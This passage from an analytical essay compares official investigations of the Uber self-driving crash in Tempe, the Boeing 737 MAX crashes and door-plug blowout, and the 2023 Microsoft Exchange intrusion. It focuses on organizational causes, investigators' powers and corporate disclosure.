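Uber's self-driving unit had no corporate safety plan, a document that sets out who is responsible for assessing and controlling risks. It also had no proper fatigue policy. The rule against phones was in a general booklet, and operators did not have to sign a separate copy.

Uber ignored its own standards most clearly in drug testing. The company required tests before employment, at random and after a crash, but the operator had never taken one, and her supervisor did not ask her to take one at the scene. Uber seems to have grown used to skipping these tests without ill effects, a pattern known as "normalization of deviance", though the NTSB did not use that phrase.

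The link to the crash is weak, however, because the NTSB itself ruled out operator fatigue and impairment as factors. It used the missing tests as evidence of a poor safety culture, and blamed that culture for the conditions that allowed the operator's distraction. "Safety culture" covers so many attitudes and habits that an investigator could find fault with it after almost any accident. The finding is persuasive mainly because the unwatched cameras and the removal of the second operator support it.

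### Arizona's oversight

Arizona let companies test self-driving cars without applying for permission. An order the governor signed on March 1, 2018, less than three weeks before the crash, added requirements for cars with nobody inside. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it did not have to submit anything to the state.

California, by contrast, reviewed applications and required special training for operators. Pennsylvania introduced a voluntary permit after the Tempe crash, and all six companies testing there applied. The state approved none of them until they supplied more information.

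It is hard to say whether a similar process in Arizona would have prevented the crash. The California conditions listed by the NTSB do not include a second operator or checks on camera footage, and the NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured how well state rules worked. An application would at least have forced Uber to explain its precautions to someone outside the company. The stronger criticism is that although Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, other companies could still legally test there in the same way as of November 2019.

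The NTSB also criticized the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, though not in its statement of probable cause. NHTSA invited companies to publish assessments of their own safety but did not require or evaluate them. Only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the assessments and evaluate them. The NTSB (2019) asked for a response within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied on March 6, but it was not required to adopt either recommendation.

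### Why the operator comes first

Read alone, the first sentence of the NTSB's probable cause attributes the crash to a distracted employee. The Columbia board had warned against investigations that stop at somebody's error, yet the NTSB, an independent body, appears to put the error first.

There is some logic to listing the operator's distraction before the missing corporate safety plan. She could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road, even if nothing else had changed. Nobody can say that a safety plan alone would probably have prevented it. In NASA's terms, her distraction was a proximate cause and the missing plan was at most a contributing factor.

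But the same reasoning would put Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's emergency braking alongside the operator's distraction. With the braking on, the car would probably have missed Herzberg or hit her much more slowly, even with the operator looking at her phone. The NTSB also wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of complacency. Uber made a serious mistake of its own by relying on one person to do something people are known to do badly.

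None of this excuses the operator, who took out her phone about 15 minutes before the drive began, so her inattention was not simply the result of a dull trip. But Uber could have expected some operators to use their phones, because it had already caught 18 doing so.

The order in which the probable cause statement lists the causes makes Tempe a slightly weaker example of an investigation reaching organizational causes, but the rest of the report largely makes up for this. Of its 19 findings, 11 concern Uber's software, management or later reforms, and only two are mainly about the operator's inattention. All six recommendations are addressed to organizations.

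### The criminal case

Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB finished its investigation, the Yavapai County Attorney announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

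The decision not to charge Uber is consistent with the NTSB's findings. Arizona had no rule requiring two operators or regular checks of camera footage, so Uber could supervise its testing program badly without necessarily committing a crime. But someone who followed only the criminal case would conclude that the crash was one employee's fault.

The two inquiries overlapped. The NTSB got the streaming records, which were central to the case against the operator, from the Tempe police. The operator also gave the NTSB an interview while she was at risk of prosecution. Another employee in her position might well refuse, and a ban on using reports in civil suits would do little to reassure them.

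### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It conducted its own review and commissioned an outside one. NTSB investigators told the company about safety problems as they found them, without waiting for the final report. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber removed the one-second suppression of braking. It also solved the supposed incompatibility with Volvo's emergency braking by changing its own radar frequencies and working with Volvo on which system's commands should take priority. This suggests Uber could have fixed the problem before the crash if it had considered it important enough. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before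 the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each test car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. The company also set up a safety department, run by people with experience in the field and separate from the development teams, and let any employee request a halt to testing.

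The NTSB thought these organizational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit, but said only that the changes had begun to address the problems. Its one recommendation to Uber was to finish building a safety management system, a formal process for finding risks and checking that the precautions against them work. Uber expected this to take until 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell the self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora.

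## The Boeing 737 MAX inquiries

Several official bodies examined the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, a 1960s airliner design updated with new engines. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing another 157 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that had certified the plane two years earlier, grounded it three days after the second crash. China, the European Union and Canada had already grounded it.

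All the inquiries found fault with the same software. They differed in how far they looked beyond it, largely because they had different questions to answer and different means of getting documents.

### How MCAS worked

The MAX's engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and sat differently on the wing, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. It moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The plane had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down even when the plane was flying normally, and it could start again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. MCAS pushed the nose down more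 than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Pilots could stop it with two switches that cut the power to the stabilizer's motor. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had no way of knowing it existed. Days after that crash, Boeing and the FAA issued warnings that described the symptoms without naming MCAS. Boeing explained the system to airlines only after they asked about it.

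### Indonesia and Annex 13

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating such accidents. The country where the plane crashed leads the inquiry, and other countries with a stake in it, such as the one where the plane was built, can send a representative. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT) therefore led the Lion Air investigation, and the NTSB took part for the United States. Australia also sent a representative, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

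Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Investigators can still criticize a company's management, but they leave questions of negligence to the courts. Before publishing, the lead country must send its draft to the other participating countries, then either amend the report in response to their comments or, if those countries wish, attach the comments.

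KNKT's October 2019 report listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). According to extracts reproduced by World of Aviation, KNKT counted anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely. This test is looser than NASA's for a root cause, and it makes organizational causes easier to include.

Five of the factors concerned the plane's design and documentation. Boeing had misjudged how pilots would respond to a malfunction, let MCAS depend on one sensor, and given pilots no guidance about MCAS. The other four concerned a repair shop's miscalibration of the sensor, the airline's installation of the sensor, an incomplete maintenance log, and the crew's handling of the emergency. The Los Angeles Times (2019) summed up the causes as design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

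The log is an example of how the factors combined. The day before the crash, a different crew had the same trouble in the same plane. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to use the two switches, and they landed safely. The captain logged several warnings afterward but did not mention the switches, so the next crew had no record that using them had helped.

KNKT was less informative about Boeing. It established what the company had assumed about pilots and noted that these assumptions matched industry guidelines, but did not explain why Boeing had stuck to them. The answer would have been in Boeing's internal correspondence, which KNKT had no legal power to demand from a company in the United States.

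The NTSB had legal power over Boeing, but it was supporting the two foreign investigations rather than leading its own. In September 2019 it sent the FAA seven recommendations on how designers should account for pilots facing several alarms at once (NTSB, 2019). Boeing had expected pilots to counter an MCAS failure within four seconds, without allowing for the other warnings that a bad sensor would set off. This was an important technical finding, but it did not explain who at Boeing had accepted the assumption or under what pressure.

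### Ethiopia and the dispute over the crew

The final report from Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, published in December 2022, attributed the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by false sensor data. The NTSB agreed about MCAS but thought the bureau had neglected the crew's performance. It believed the pilots could have recovered the plane if they had managed the emergency properly under the procedures they had been given. France's investigation agency, the BEA, also objected to how the report dealt with the crew's performance. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, both agencies said the bureau had ignored or suppressed information from the flight recorders.

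The bureau left the NTSB's comments out of its report, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. The following month the NTSB (2023) challenged several more findings, including the bureau's claim that an electrical fault had caused the false readings. The NTSB thought something, probably a bird, had struck the sensor.

Both sides had interests to protect. The Ethiopian bureau belonged to the transport ministry of a government that owned the airline. The NTSB, which Boeing was advising, represented the country where the plane was designed and certified. The BEA's agreement with the NTSB is more persuasive, because France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main competitor.

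The dispute over blame involves the airline as well as the pilots and the manufacturer, because the crew's performance depended partly on their employer's training. The captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator, although Ethiopian Airlines was among the first carriers to buy one. The first officer had 207 hours on 737s. The bureau said little about the crew, and so also avoided questions about how the state-owned airline had prepared them.

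### The technical review of certification

In 2019 the FAA commissioned an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how the agency had certified the MAX's flight controls. The team reported its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, led its 28 members, who came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, including those of China, the European Union and Indonesia.

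The review team did not look very independent. The FAA set the scope and supplied some of the members, though none of them had worked on certifying the MAX. The team submitted its findings to Ali Bahrami, the head of aviation safety at the agency it was reviewing. The team relied on cooperation for its evidence, which included certification documents held by Boeing that it reviewed for two weeks.

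The review panel found that the FAA's "limited involvement" and poor awareness of MCAS left it unable to properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying the system (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). The panel also concluded that the FAA had assigned too few specialists and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees who approved designs on the FAA's behalf (Insurance Journal, 2019).

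The team's most general criticism was that a plane could comply with every rule and still be unsafe. Because the MAX was a modified 737, Boeing had to reassess only the parts it changed and the areas those changes affected. The team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, but that the process did not adequately address how changes might interact with each other or with the pilots' limitations. Hart suggested that poor communication might explain why nobody had dealt with the dangers of MCAS as it changed from a fairly benign system to a much more aggressive one.

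The team's foreign members probably did much to make up for the FAA's control. Their authorities had their own decisions to make about the plane and little reason to protect the FAA's reputation. Members also didn't have to agree on recommendations, so the FAA's members could not veto any. But the team's task was to review certification, so it could report signs of pressure on Boeing's employees without tracing that pressure to a contract, a deadline or an executive.

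### The House committee and the price of training

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure had no such restriction. Over 18 months it held five hearings, conducted about two dozen official interviews and collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Its Democratic staff wrote the final report, which Republicans on the committee called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's language is more accusatory than an accident investigator's would be, but its main findings rest largely on Boeing's own documents and on interviews with the people who ran the MAX program.

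The committee's first theme was production pressure. Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus model, the A320neo. Managers of the MAX program kept a countdown clock in their conference room, much like the screen saver that counted down to NASA's space station deadline. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 work hours from one set of tests on the plane's electronics to save money. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the MAX factory, warned the head of the 737 program that overworked staff and schedule pressure were endangering safety. He later recommended halting production, but Boeing kept increasing it.

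Some of this evidence is only weakly connected to the crashes. The committee acknowledged that there was no evidence that the production problems Pierson had identified contributed to either crash. It is also unclear whether the canceled hours of testing would have exposed the flaw in MCAS.

Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines is much better evidence. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to cut the price by at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots moving from the previous 737 to train in a simulator. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

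The committee traced the effects of this incentive through the program:

- Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, confirmed that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".
- In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's request for a backup speed indicator, partly because it might have led to simulator training.
- In June 2013 employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They feared that calling it new would mean "greater certification and training impact".
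- On March 30, 2016, Teal and the program's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps on March 30. Even so, the sequence links a financial incentive to particular decisions about MCAS. The Columbia board never fully established a similar link between NASA's deadline and the agency's decisions about the foam.

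### What Boeing did not disclose

Another of the committee's five themes was a "culture of concealment". The strongest example is a November 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that it had told the FAA, airlines or other pilots.

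The result came from a single pilot in a simulator, and the rules did not require Boeing to share it. But it contradicted the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, and Boeing recorded the result repeatedly. It is therefore hard to attribute the assumption only to industry guidelines.

Another example was an alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing learned that the alert did not work on most MAX planes, and planned to fix it in 2020. The company drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 planes without a working alert. Boeing did not consider the alert critical to safety, but KNKT listed its absence among the factors in the crash because the alert could have helped mechanics find the bad sensor.

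Important information also failed to reach people inside Boeing, a problem that "concealment" does not cover. Teal told the committee that when he approved the MCAS redesign, he did not know that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it. He had relied on engineers who did not report to him. "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me," he said. The person with authority to approve the design was not in a position to judge it, which is a clear organizational cause and did not require anyone to deceive him.

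### Delegated certification

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of every new plane. Through its Organization Designation Authorization program, the agency lets manufacturers appoint employees to certify much of the work on its behalf. Boeing called these employees authorized representatives. They were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

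The committee documented four instances in which representatives on the MAX program failed to act in the FAA's interests. One representative had agreed with the 2013 plan to play down MCAS. At least four knew about the 10-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had reported it to the FAA.

Some representatives raised the right questions. In 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, a representative asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty. A colleague incorrectly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The representative did not pass the concern to the FAA.

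A whistleblower gave the committee an internal survey from November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. More than 520 people in Boeing's delegated certification program took part. Of those who answered, 39 percent said they had experienced undue pressure, and 80 percent of that group had experienced it more than once. The reasons they gave included heavy workloads, the schedule, and their dual role as Boeing's experts and the FAA's representatives. In the same survey, 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

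When asked about the survey at a hearing, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97 percent of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. Ninety percent also felt comfortable raising it with their managers. These figures are somewhat reassuring, but a reporting procedure is of limited use if more than a quarter of people fear using it. The survey covered Boeing's representatives in general and does not prove that pressure changed any decision about MCAS. It is more convincing alongside the e-mails, which show representatives dropping particular concerns.

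FAA managers also contributed to the problem. The committee heard from career officials whose superiors had overruled technical experts in Boeing's favor. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The agency had also begun its first detailed review of MCAS, and a February 2019 draft found that Boeing had broken no rules. The committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate, a conclusion similar to the technical review's.

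### Who could get the documents

Investigators could establish the failure of MCAS mostly from the wreckage, flight data and design documents, but the findings about Boeing's motives depended on internal records.

| Finding | Main evidence | How investigators got it |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS | Flight recorders and maintenance records | KNKT gathered it as lead investigator |
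| The FAA understood too little about MCAS | Certification documents and briefings | The FAA and Boeing cooperated with the Joint Authorities Technical Review |
| Employees played down MCAS to limit training | E-mails and meeting notes | Boeing gave them to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure |
| Boeing's representatives felt undue pressure | Internal survey | A whistleblower supplied it |
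| The FAA's draft review found no violations | Unfinished FAA report | The FAA's parent department let committee staff read it but refused to give them a copy |

House committees can issue subpoenas, but this one said it obtained records through letters of request. Boeing was probably more willing to cooperate because it knew that refusing could lead to a subpoena and a public fight. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, was less forthcoming. After 17 months, the committee still could not find out which of its requests the department had finished answering.

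The committee had to know about the survey before it could use its legal power to obtain it. The whistleblower and the committee's hotline made that possible. KNKT could in principle have received the same leak, but it would have found it harder to follow up, whereas the committee could question Muilenburg about the survey in public.

### Boeing's explanation

In a statement that Flightradar24 published, Boeing responded to KNKT's findings by promising to prevent the same flight conditions from recurring and called safety "an enduring value". It redesigned MCAS so that the system uses both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly. These changes addressed the first two safety issues that the FAA (2021) listed in its review of the plane's return to service.

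Boeing said in written answers to the committee that it had relied on "well-accepted, industry-wide assumptions" about pilots, which had proved inaccurate in these accidents. Muilenburg acknowledged competitive pressure but testified that it never took priority over safety.

Boeing changed its organization without saying publicly that the organization had helped to cause the crashes. After a review by board members, it created a permanent safety committee on the board and a new safety organization, and made engineers across the company report to the chief engineer. The last change addresses the arrangement Teal had described, in which the engineers he relied on did not work for him.

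### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case. They alleged that two of Boeing's technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training MAX pilots needed. The department said that the misconduct was not pervasive at Boeing and that senior managers had not facilitated it.

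Prosecutors charged only one of the two, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737. Forkner had boasted to a colleague of saving Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of simulator training. A jury acquitted him in March 2022.

The House committee's evidence shows that Forkner wrote those messages while pursuing an objective that the program's leaders had set and that Boeing had backed with a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In September 2016 the company gave his team an award for helping to keep the training requirement low.

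This doesn't necessarily contradict the prosecutors, who needed evidence of a crime. A manager can legally decide that a plane should need little new training, and that decision can still encourage an employee to mislead a regulator. The Justice Department later concluded that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement, but a judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the department's request.

### The door plug

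On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9, a longer version of the MAX, soon after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that some airlines use as an emergency exit. Nobody died, but a flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries. This accident happened in the United States, so the NTSB led the investigation and could examine Boeing directly.

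The NTSB found that the plane had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the door plug in place. In September 2023, Boeing workers had opened the plug so that a supplier's crew could repair damaged rivets beside it. Boeing's procedures required a record whenever workers removed a part, but nobody created one. That record would have prompted an inspection after the workers put the part back.

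When the NTSB asked for documents about the work, Boeing said it could find none. The factory's security system had recorded over its footage. Investigators interviewed workers but could not establish who had closed the plug without its bolts. The NTSB's subpoena power was of little help because nobody had documented the work.

The NTSB identified an organizational cause despite the missing record. In June 2025 it determined that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the parts-removal process consistently. Only one member of the door team had opened a door plug before, and that person was on vacation when the work took place. The NTSB also named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor, because the agency had failed to make Boeing correct repeated, systemic problems with the same process.

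This order reverses the Tempe report's, which put the operator's distraction first and Uber's management second. One reason may be that investigators could not identify a worker whose mistake they could list first. But the order also fits the evidence, because Boeing had known for years that workers were not reliably following the procedure designed to catch missing bolts.

At a media briefing in June 2024, a Boeing executive disclosed non-public information from the investigation and discussed possible causes. This broke the NTSB's rules for companies that take part in its investigations. The NTSB also objected that Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a search for the person who did the work, when its purpose was to find the probable cause. Boeing remained a party to the investigation but lost access to the information the NTSB was gathering. The NTSB also barred the company from questioning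 other participants at a hearing that August and said it would subpoena Boeing to appear.

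## The Cyber Safety Review Board's report on Microsoft

A 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's e-mail service allows a more direct comparison than the transport accidents do, because the company published its own explanation and a government board then investigated the same incident. In May and June 2023, hackers got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers took about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) attributed the intrusion to Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a group linked to the Chinese government.

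The hackers forged login tokens using a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems use to mark tokens as genuine, so they did not need anyone's password. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts. It should not have worked on Exchange Online, the mail service for businesses and governments, but a flaw in how that service checked tokens meant that the hackers could use it to access almost any account there.

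The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The department's security staff had written an alert for unusual access to mailboxes, using a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium license. They contacted Microsoft on June 16, and ten days later the company realized that someone was forging tokens with its key.

### Microsoft's explanation

In Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), a postmortem dated September 6, the company announced that its technical investigation had concluded. It gave this account of the theft:

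1. In April 2021, the system that signed consumer tokens crashed and saved a snapshot of what it had been doing, known as a crash dump.
2. The snapshot should have left out the key, but a timing fault let the key through.
3. The snapshot went from an isolated network to a debugging system on Microsoft's corporate network, which was connected to the internet. Microsoft's scans for stray credentials missed the key.
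4. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to the debugging system.

Microsoft called this "the most probable mechanism" but acknowledged that it no longer had logs that could show the theft. It also said that a consumer key had opened business mail because the mail system's developers wrongly assumed that a shared software library checked which kind of account a key was for.

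Microsoft gave a fairly detailed account and admitted several mistakes. It said it had corrected five separate faults, and ended with four improvements to its software, scanning and documentation. But it did not mention any management decision, or explain in the post why a key from 2016 still worked in 2023.

### The missing crash dump

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had no evidence that the key had ever been in a crash dump. The company had only determined that such a leak was technically possible. Soon after publishing the post, Microsoft realized that parts of it were wrong. It told the Board so in November 2023 but did not correct the post.

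The Board repeatedly asked Microsoft when it would correct the post. Early in the review, Microsoft described the errors as "not material". It later declined to explain how it was deciding whether to update the post, saying that this would disclose privileged communications with its lawyers. On March 5, 2024, it told the Board that it would publish an update soon. Microsoft published the correction a week later, eight days before the date on the Board's report.

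In the correction, Microsoft conceded that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It also revised its description of the timing fault, saying that the fault could have let a crash dump leave the secure network but did not affect whether the dump contained the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that the key had leaked through operational errors and that the hackers had reached it through the engineer's account. Microsoft presented the update as part of its commitment to transparency and did not mention the Board.

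The delay mattered because a company that doesn't know how it lost a key can't be sure it has fixed the problem. For six months, customers who relied on the post would have thought Microsoft had found and fixed it. Microsoft might eventually have corrected the post without outside pressure, but the timing suggests the Board's questions were a major reason for the correction.

The Board didn't solve the theft either. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses about it and was still investigating them when the Board finished.

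### The decision to stop replacing keys

The Board did not know how the hackers got the key, but it found organizational causes by asking why the key was still useful to them.

Companies replace signing keys regularly so that a stolen one soon becomes worthless. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft had automated this process for its business accounts but replaced consumer keys by hand, and only occasionally. After this manual process contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had not finished automating the process and had no alert to warn staff about old keys. Microsoft had meant to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but it was still valid more than two years later.

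Microsoft's decision to stop replacing keys by hand after an outage is the Board's strongest evidence, because the reason for the decision is known and its link to the intrusion is easy to follow. The Board reasoned that the key used in the intrusion would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys by hand, finished automating the process or set up an alert, though an alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The decision also put keeping the service running ahead of security, which may have been sensible in the week after the outage but is hard to defend as a policy for two years.

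Nobody knows how the hackers stole the key, so they might have been able to steal a newer one. Replacing keys regularly would still have limited how long they could use a stolen one.

The Board gave seven reasons for judging Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". One of the stronger ones is that other large cloud providers had defenses that Microsoft lacked. After a 2009 attack, Google rebuilt its login system to record the tokens it issued, where possible, so that it could recognize forgeries. Once the Microsoft intrusion became public, Google linked the 2009 attackers to Storm-0558. This supports the view that Microsoft's errors were avoidable, since a competitor had dealt with the same threat years earlier.

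Another reason was that Microsoft did not notice a compromised laptop at a company it had bought before letting the laptop connect to its own network. This allowed Storm-0558 into Microsoft's network in 2021, but Microsoft had no direct evidence linking that break-in to the theft of the key. The Board also cited a separate Russian intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024. That intrusion can't have contributed to the earlier one, though it suggests Microsoft's security still had serious weaknesses.

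The Board described "a corporate culture that deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), who had sat on the Board for the National Security Agency, called the decisions behind this culture a root cause of the intrusion. In its report, the Board used "root cause" for the unsolved question of how the hackers got the key, which is closer to how engineers use the term.

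"Security culture" is as vague a term as the "safety culture" that the NTSB criticized at Uber, and the Board was less specific about people than the best transport investigations were. It did not say who stopped the replacement of keys, even by job title, or whether anyone objected. It warned that "financial or other go-to-market factors" should not undermine security, but it quoted no e-mail or budget showing that they influenced this decision, whereas the House committee that investigated Boeing could cite a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars as evidence of such pressure.

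The clearest commercial decision in the report is Microsoft's decision to charge extra for the log that exposed the intrusion. Few of the other victims, if any, had bought it. When the Commerce Department tried to investigate, Microsoft could turn the log on but could not supply earlier records. The Board told cloud providers to stop charging for logs of this kind.

The Board addressed four of its 25 recommendations specifically to Microsoft. It wanted the chief executive and the board of directors to publish a plan for security reforms, with deadlines, and to hold senior managers accountable for carrying it out. It also suggested that Microsoft prioritize security over new features until it had made substantial improvements. Microsoft's own postmortem includes no similar remedies.

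### Microsoft's response

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to the House Homeland Security Committee in June 2024. In his written testimony, *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (Smith, 2024), he accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised. He promised that Microsoft would act on all 16 recommendations that applied to it, and said that it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security work. Some of this work had begun in November 2023, before the Board reported.

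The chief executive, Satya Nadella, had written to all employees that they should "Do security" if they had to choose between security and another priority. The Board had quoted a very similar instruction that Bill Gates sent to staff in 2002 and concluded that the company had since drifted away from it, so a second memo is not very reassuring. Microsoft's decision to tie part of senior executives' pay to security is more promising, but according to The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024), Smith could not tell the committee how this would work in practice.

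### A board of volunteers

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, after Russian hackers used SolarWinds software to break into federal agencies. The Board was loosely modeled on the NTSB and began work in early 2022. A president can't give such a board money or subpoena power without Congress. According to ProPublica, the Board had no dedicated funding, no full-time staff, and no power to compel evidence. Its 15 members, eight from government and seven from the private sector, were unpaid.

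The Board was more independent of Microsoft than of the government. It was part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose secretary could decide what it investigated, and its chair, Robert Silvers, was a senior DHS official. Three agencies that had helped respond to the intrusion, including the FBI, gave evidence to the Board and also had officials on it.

Members had to step aside if a review examined their employer's products or those of a competitor. Three of the private-sector members did so for the Microsoft review, including the deputy chair, Heather Adkins of Google. That left four private-sector members and eight officials. Dmitri Alperovitch, who served as deputy chair instead, was a co-founder of CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft, though CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* lists him as its former chief technology officer. (CISA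 is the DHS agency that ran the Board.)

Smith complained at the hearing that it was probably a mistake to include people who worked for Microsoft's competitors. Another committee member pointed out that those people had taken no part in the report. Smith's objection is therefore a fairly weak criticism of this review, and it is hard to reconcile with his acceptance of every finding.

### Why Microsoft cooperated

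Microsoft itself told the Board that it had stopped replacing consumer keys. The most damaging fact in the report came from a voluntary briefing.

The Board gathered evidence from 20 organizations. The State and Commerce Departments described what Microsoft had told them and when, so the Board did not have to rely on the company's version. Amazon, Google and Oracle explained how they protected their own keys. Those comparisons made it much easier for the Board to show that Microsoft's practices were unusually poor.

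Microsoft had strong reasons to help with the inquiry. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee, described some of them at a hearing (Miller, *TRANSCRIPT*, 2024). The company supplied an estimated 85 percent of the federal government's productivity software, and a reported 25 to 30 percent of its government revenue came from contracts won without competition. Hackers had just used its product to read a cabinet secretary's e-mail. Microsoft would have found it difficult to refuse such an important customer.

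Refusing to cooperate might also have led to stronger powers for the Board. DHS (2023) had already sent Congress a draft bill that would make the Board permanent and give it limited subpoena power, which only its government members could vote to use. Thompson warned at the hearing that any company that obstructed a future review would speed up such proposals. Silvers told Federal News Network that the Board had not needed a subpoena so far.

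The Board reported that Microsoft had cooperated fully, but Microsoft chose which records to hand over, and the Board could not demand the e-mails in which managers discussed the 2021 outage. This may be why the report describes the decision to stop replacing keys but not the people who made it. A subpoena might have produced those e-mails, but probably not the conversations that Microsoft withheld as legally privileged. A company that sold little to the government would have had less to lose by refusing to cooperate at all.

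### The SolarWinds review that never happened

Biden ordered the Board to begin with SolarWinds, but DHS had it examine a flaw in Log4j, free software that millions of computers used. The Board's second review covered the hacking group Lapsus$, and its third covered the Microsoft case.

Silvers told ProPublica that others had already studied SolarWinds closely. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, initially found that the Board had not carried out the order. After DHS objected, the office accepted two documents as a substitute. One was an unpublished White House review that the auditors had not seen. The other was the Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes.

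Senator Ron Wyden suspected that DHS had avoided the case because a review would have exposed serious negligence by the government. His suspicion is unproven, but a federal intrusion detection system had missed the attack, and a department that chooses which cases to review has a reason to avoid any that might embarrass it. The NTSB is better protected from this conflict of interest because it is a separate agency.

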